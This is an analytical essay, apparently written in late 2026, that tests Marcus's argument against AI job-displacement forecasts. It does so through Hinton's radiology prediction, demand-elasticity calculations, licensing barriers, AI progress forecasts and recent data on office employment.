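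Marcus mostly has in mind the leaders of AI companies, and they did err in the direction he describes. Todd finds that they were slightly too optimistic, and suggests that what they said would happen in six months took between six and eighteen. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence within about two years, also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, put actual progress at about 65% of its pace, and later raised this to 75%. But the scenario's revenue forecast for the biggest AI company was too low, at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

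AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a harsher picture. This small site grades the "loudest public predictions about AI", and only one of the five it has settled came true, the Olympiad gold medal. The other four were all too high: Hinton on radiologists, Musk on AI smarter than any human, Amodei on AI writing 90% of code, and OpenAI's Sam Altman on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025. Forecasts get attention by being bold, so this sample is a reasonable guide to the ones that make headlines, where Marcus's advice works best, but not to AI forecasts in general.

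The size of the discount matters, though. On Todd's figures, a reader should treat a company leader's two-year forecast as two to six years. A reader who went further and sided with the typical expert would have been decades too late on mathematics, a much larger error than the one they were trying to avoid.

### The Nobel-level forecasts in late 2026

Marcus's comparison of Hinton with Amodei and Clark could be tested sooner than he expected. In 2025 he had doubted that AI would soon "conceive of and execute" Nobel-calibre work on its own, noting that people still chose the research goals even in the best projects.

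On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. If mathematics had a Nobel Prize, this proof would be as strong a candidate as any. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the proof was verified by the community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. He also quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said that a week earlier forecasters had still expected the problem to remain unsolved until 2035.

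Two days after the announcement, Marcus replied that current AI could not have done this alone. Alpöge had worked with Claude for months, and nobody had simply asked it to solve the problem. This is a fair description of how the work began, but Claude's share grew, and Alpöge said that it had "far outpaced" him near the end. Singal (2026) reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, which covers a failed attempt to debunk the proof, that Alpöge gave Claude more of the credit.

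Other open problems are a better test than the Riemann proof of what AI can do alone. Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of them by October. Most of these solutions came from OpenAI, which had run a model on about 4,000 problems, usually with a single prompt for each. People still chose the problems, so AI had not conceived of the work in Marcus's sense. But about a year and a half after he wrote, it had done a great deal of original mathematics with almost no guidance.

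Marcus's better argument is about how far the result generalises. He points out that Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and its library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, which people spent years building. Biology and business have nothing similar, and answers there are much harder to check. He says he predicted in 2024 that methods based on verification would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far they have. Lean is also the kind of symbolic software he has long wanted to combine with neural networks.

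He then compares the proof to the moment in 1997 when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess and little else followed. This comparison is less convincing because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and reads scans.

Amodei's forecast covered "most relevant fields", and he named biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. The forecast has come true for mathematics on his earliest date, 2026, and is debatable for programming. In biology and writing, AI has produced nothing that would obviously put it above a Nobel laureate, so the forecast as a whole has not been met in early December 2026. It has not failed either, because "as early as" sets no deadline, and Clark's window runs into early 2027. At the first date in Hinton's prediction, hardly any product was attempting what he had described. The Nobel-level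 forecasts have done much better, and Marcus's parallel between them and Hinton's prediction looks wrong for mathematics and unproven for the other fields.

### Marcus's own forecasts

Marcus has been more willing than most critics to put dates on his views. He would have won the bet he offered Musk in 2024. Marcus writes in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that an investor raised the stake to ten million dollars.

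Marcus also publishes yearly lists of predictions. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) was highly confident, among other things, that AGI would not arrive that year, that AI models would earn little or no profit and that American consumers would still have little legal protection from AI. By his own count in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions came true, a miss rate of 6%. The calibrated forecaster in the example above would miss at about the same rate.

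Marcus scored this list himself, and many of the items say that something will not happen within a year. Such predictions are usually safe. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that assumed no change. Marcus deserves some credit for a good score on these items because it shows that he doesn't overestimate short-term change, but it is weaker evidence that he can tell when a big change is coming.

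Marcus's record is worse here. In 2022 he suggested that deep learning might already be approaching diminishing returns from larger models and more data. He hedged this with "may" and "perhaps", but the following years went against him. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the coming progress in mathematics, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy", as Todd recalls. That dismissal was as confident as Hinton's "completely obvious", and it proved wrong in little more than a year. Quoting it against Marcus for the next decade, as he has quoted Hinton, would be an equally selective use of one miss.

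The best test of Marcus's judgement is a bet that is still running. He made it on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms and lists ten tasks, from following the plot of a new film to writing Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. To break even at those odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning and Marcus only 9%, so the bet is good evidence that Brundage was confident but very little evidence that Marcus was.

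In September 2026 Marcus put the number of solved tasks at "approximately zero". That count was already severe, and it has become harder to defend since November. One task is to turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, and Claude has now done this for a proof far longer than any in the journals. The formal test requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas, and the judges have not ruled on it. Marcus would still win if he conceded that task and six others.

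## Hinton's later explanations and whether radiology is a guide to other jobs

Hinton stood by the radiology prediction at first. In 2017 he repeated it to the physician Siddhartha Mukherjee, who was writing for The New Yorker. He again compared radiologists to the coyote and said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. *AI versus MD* (Mukherjee, 2017) quotes him as adding that it might take ten years, and then saying, "I said this at a hospital. It did not go down too well."

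By May 2025, Hinton had changed his account. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he told The New York Times by email that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected a "combination of A.I. and a radiologist" to interpret most medical images.

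In June 2026 Hinton went further, telling Big Technology that his radiology forecast was "a bad prediction" and giving two main reasons. One was that "health care is elastic", so faster reading leads to more scans instead of fewer radiologists. The other was that he hadn't known enough about what radiologists do. He had based his idea of the job on a former student with a medical degree who had done a doctorate with him, did not particularly like people, and took a job interpreting scans all day.

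Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on "a few very tricky cases", but he gives no date. He no longer predicts that AI will displace radiologists. When the interviewer asked whether there would be fewer of them than today, he said he didn't know for sure.

### His explanations and his 2016 words

Hinton's later claim that he meant only image analysis fits his statement that deep learning would do better than radiologists. But it doesn't fit his advice to stop training them or his remark that there were already plenty, because both are about how many doctors hospitals need.

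The story about the former student explains this better. If Hinton thought that radiologists only read scans, then he meant what he said in 2016 and was mistaken about the job, rather than speaking too broadly. "Wrong on timing but not direction" is fair for the reading of scans, but the number of radiologists rose, whereas he had implied it would fall.

Hinton also remembers the occasion incompletely. He told Big Technology that he hadn't thought of the prediction as a public statement because it was "just a lecture at a hospital". He did say it at a hospital, as the 2017 quotation confirms, but the well-known version comes from a filmed conference. Some of his defenders also treat it as a casual comment, including West (2025), who calls it "an offhand remark/hope" in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*. But Hinton made the prediction at a hospital, at a conference and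 to a national magazine, so he evidently believed it.

### How many more scans it takes

Demand is elastic when it rises strongly as a service becomes cheaper. Hinton had already made the general argument in June 2025, saying there is almost no limit to how much health care people can absorb if it costs them nothing (Fortune, 2025). For radiology, the question is how many extra scans would keep radiologists as busy as before.

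If radiologists spend a third of their time reading scans and AI halves the reading time, the total time per scan falls by a sixth. The number of scans would then have to rise by 20% to keep total hours unchanged. If AI did all the reading, the time per scan would fall by a third, and the number of scans would have to rise by 50%.

This assumes that radiologists' other work grows with the number of scans. Discussing results with other doctors probably does, but teaching may not. If none of the other work grew, scans would have to double to make up for the halved reading time, and no number of scans would make up for AI doing all the reading.

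The share of time radiologists spend reading scans is uncertain. Gans puts diagnosis at about a third. *Reading Times of Common Musculoskeletal MRI Examinations* cites an estimate that other tasks and interruptions can take up to half of a radiologist's time, which would leave at least half for reading. In *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz (2025) averages two observational studies to get two-thirds. That may be too high for hospital radiologists, because it includes time spent performing procedures and one of the studies followed a single trainee. It may be too low outside teaching hospitals, and Langlotz also ran his calculations with 80%.

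The answer depends heavily on this share:

| Share of time spent reading | Extra scans needed if AI halves reading time | Extra scans needed if AI does all the reading |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 20% | 50% |
| Two thirds | 50% | 200% |
| All of it | 100% | No increase is enough |

Hinton's former student belongs in the bottom row. For a radiologist like him, the coyote comparison would have been reasonable.

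Cheaper reading probably wouldn't attract enough extra scans by itself. If the radiologist accounts for a third of the price of a scan and the hospital passes on the whole saving, cutting the radiologist's time per scan by a sixth lowers the price by less than 6%. The number of scans would have to rise by 20% to keep radiologists' total working time the same. That would be an unusually strong response to a small price cut, and insured patients may not notice the price at all. Shorter waits might matter more, because some centres have had backlogs of more than a month and could use the extra capacity immediately.

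Elastic demand also explains little of what has happened so far. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that radiology caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes some of the growth to AI tools that made imaging cheaper and faster, but Americans also got older and more of them had health insurance. Langlotz thinks the detection and triage tools now approved have only a minimal effect on radiologists' workload. If so, they can't have made reading scans much cheaper, and most of the growth must have had other causes.

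That could change soon. Langlotz estimated how 15 uses of AI would affect each of a radiologist's tasks and projected a 33% fall in hours worked within five years, with a range of 14% to 49%. Most of the reduction would come from software that drafts reports and from letting AI clear normal mammograms and X-rays without a doctor. Many of the inputs are his own guesses, because nobody has measured the effects.

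Langlotz expects growth in imaging to more than offset the saving, but his figures don't clearly support this. Scans would have to rise by about 50% in five years to offset a 33% cut in hours. He reports that cross-sectional scans, such as CT and MRI, nearly doubled over the past decade, which works out at about 40% in five years. At that rate, total hours would fall by around 6%. Radiology is short enough of staff to absorb this, and he thinks the 33% projection is at the high end because hospitals will adopt the tools in phases.

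### The canary argument

Gans thinks radiology's survival is good news for other workers. Some people had called radiologists the canary in the coal mine, and he argues that although a canary can die for reasons other than gas, a live one means the air is safe. Radiology was at clear risk from AI and radiologists are thriving, so Gans says we should be more confident that AI will not displace people, though he adds that the signal isn't perfect.

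Radiologists have so far had little exposure to software that could do most of their reading. Gans himself writes that AI diagnosis covers a very small number of uses, and Langlotz's estimate of the effect on workload is consistent with this. The survival of radiologists' jobs is therefore good evidence that a job can last ten years after AI first does well on tests of its main task, but weak evidence about what happens once AI does that task cheaply and well in practice.

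A more general version of the argument relies on the difference between tasks and jobs. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) quotes the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, who describe most jobs as "bundles of tasks that must be performed together". Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that when AI automates one or two tasks, doctors spend more time on the others. He compared them to accountants, who moved into advisory work after spreadsheets took over their routine calculations.

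Herpfer concludes that most jobs are probably reasonably safe in the medium run, as long as AI doesn't reach AGI. That condition matters a lot, because AI leaders who predict mass unemployment usually expect AI that can do nearly all the tasks in a job. Someone who expects AGI within a few years could agree with everything Herpfer says about radiologists and still expect most office jobs to disappear. Their disagreement would be about how capable AI will become, which the number of radiologists can't settle.

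### Law, billing and malpractice insurance

West argued in a December 2025 post that radiologists are a poor guide because they have protections that most workers lack. Patients can't legally use AI in place of a radiologist, providers can't bill for an AI radiologist, and malpractice insurance doesn't cover one. To check the legal point, he had a chatbot pick ten AI radiology products at random and then verified each one himself. Patients could not legally use any of the ten on their own. Only one had a billing code, which providers could use only in combination with human work.

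Ten products is a small sample. Even if a quarter of all products were open to patients, a random ten would include none about 6% of the time. A commenter called titotal made a better objection, which is that patients have to go to a hospital for the scan anyway. The realistic threat to radiologists is that a hospital will have other staff take the scans and will buy the interpretation from an AI company.

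West replied that the rules depend on whether the user has a licence, not on whether the user is a patient. The authorisation for the first product on his list restricts its use to specialists in the brain's blood vessels or people with similar training. He wasn't sure whether a technician could qualify, but he doubted that a hospital would risk the lawsuits. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports a barrier that clearly does apply to hospitals. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans, pay for a scan to be read only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

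titotal also suggested that the law may forbid these uses because the software isn't good enough yet. West partly accepted this, though he noted that American businesses can't supply glasses without an eye examination either, so a product can be quite safe and still face such rules. If titotal is right, some of the legal protection will weaken as the software improves.

These legal barriers only partly explain why radiologists have kept their jobs. They prevent full replacement by requiring a doctor to sign each report, but they don't stop a hospital from giving one radiologist twice as many scans. If AI had doubled reading speed while the number of scans stayed the same, hospitals would have needed fewer radiologists under the same laws. Radiologists have avoided cuts because the number of scans has grown and current tools have had only a modest effect.

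West is right that pay is a better measure than headcount. The number of training places limits the supply of radiologists, so demand could fall a long way before anyone lost a job, and pay would drop first. But pay also rose, to an average of $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than the year before, according to a survey by the medical news site Medscape that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. The displacement forecast therefore failed by West's own measure, and his argument is only about whether workers in other jobs can expect the same.

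Many other professions have similar protections. One reader of *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* guessed that a surprisingly narrow set of jobs remains once we exclude physical work and office jobs that exist because law or custom requires a person. Radiology may well be a good guide to other licensed professions, but it is a worse guide to jobs that need no licence, such as answering a company's phones.

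### Hinton's forecasts for other jobs

Hinton now contrasts radiology with call centres. He thinks demand for call centres is much less elastic, since people won't complain much more about their bills when complaining becomes cheaper, and he expects AI to replace all the workers. He described call-centre workers to Big Technology as poorly trained, badly paid and often unsure of the right answer.

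The point about demand is plausible, but Hinton may be repeating the mistake he had just admitted. The interviewer replied that companies building AI for customer service say it handles the password resets while people spend longer on the remaining calls. Those companies have a reason to play down job losses, but their account again shows the difference between a task and a job, and Hinton gave no sign of having studied call-centre work more closely than he had studied radiology.

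Hinton is also pessimistic about programmers. Ma reported his December 2025 prediction that software projects would need very few people within a few years. Hinton did not apply his own test, whether demand is elastic, to software. If software becomes much cheaper, companies may order much more of it, and demand could be at least as elastic as demand for scans.

Hinton made his broadest forecast in September 2025, when he told the Financial Times that AI will create massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits. Two months later, in a discussion with Senator Bernie Sanders, he said more cautiously that massive unemployment "seems very likely to a large number of people", according to Fortune. He gave no date in either statement, which makes them less useful than the radiology prediction because nobody can say when they will have failed.

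### Employment outside radiology

The latest American figures are worse for office workers than for radiologists. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. White-collar employment is now about 1.5 million below its 2005–2019 trend. The researchers say this shortfall comes from employers hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs.

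They also caution that AI may not explain the whole gap. Interest rates rose, and companies had hired far too many people during the pandemic. The timing gives some support to these other causes. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that office employment began shrinking long before AI threatened widespread job losses, although output in the same sectors kept growing. The affected sectors also account for only about 22% of American employment, according to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026).

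Comparing groups of workers gives better evidence than measuring a gap from a trend. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses payroll records from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider. It finds that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other occupations, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The estimate allows for shocks to individual firms, so it doesn't simply reflect some employers cutting back on all hiring. The losses were concentrated where AI automates work instead of assisting with it, and the result held when the researchers left out technology firms.

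*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found a similar pattern among new graduates. Those from the degree subjects most exposed to AI were initially 5 percentage points less likely to be employed and earned 13% less, partly because they moved into lower-paid sectors.

In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations and found slower real wage growth where people used AI most, but no detectable effect on employment. Both work for the investment firm Apollo. Their study looked at whole occupations, which could hide job losses among the youngest workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that most of the adjustment was in employment, with little in pay. Both studies found changes in jobs exposed to AI, but they differ on which workers were harmed.

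None of this amounts to mass unemployment. It is also far short of the May 2025 forecast by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, though those five years don't end until 2030. But it does show another problem with Marcus's count of replaced workers. In office work, that count would miss people whom employers never hired.

### Evidence that would help or hurt Marcus's case

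Marcus wants readers to discount displacement forecasts in general. His strongest evidence would be the survival of jobs where AI does the main task well and the law doesn't protect the worker, such as call centre work. If call centre employment and pay hold up for several years while AI answers most routine calls, Hinton will have made the same mistake twice, and radiology will look like part of a pattern. If the jobs disappear, radiologists will look like an exception, protected by licences and a growing number of scans.

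Hiring of young office workers provides another test. If it recovers once interest rates fall and companies no longer have excess staff from pandemic hiring, AI was probably a small part of the problem, as Marcus would expect. A gap that persisted through a strong economy and widened in the occupations where AI automates the most would count against him.

Radiology could still provide evidence for either side. Langlotz's larger savings depend on AI drafting reports and clearing normal scans on its own, and hospitals have barely begun using it for either. If time per scan falls by a third and radiologists' pay keeps rising, Marcus's case will be much stronger, because the job will have survived software that does a large part of its work. If pay falls, that would suggest Hinton was wrong about the date and about how much other work the job involves, but not about the threat.
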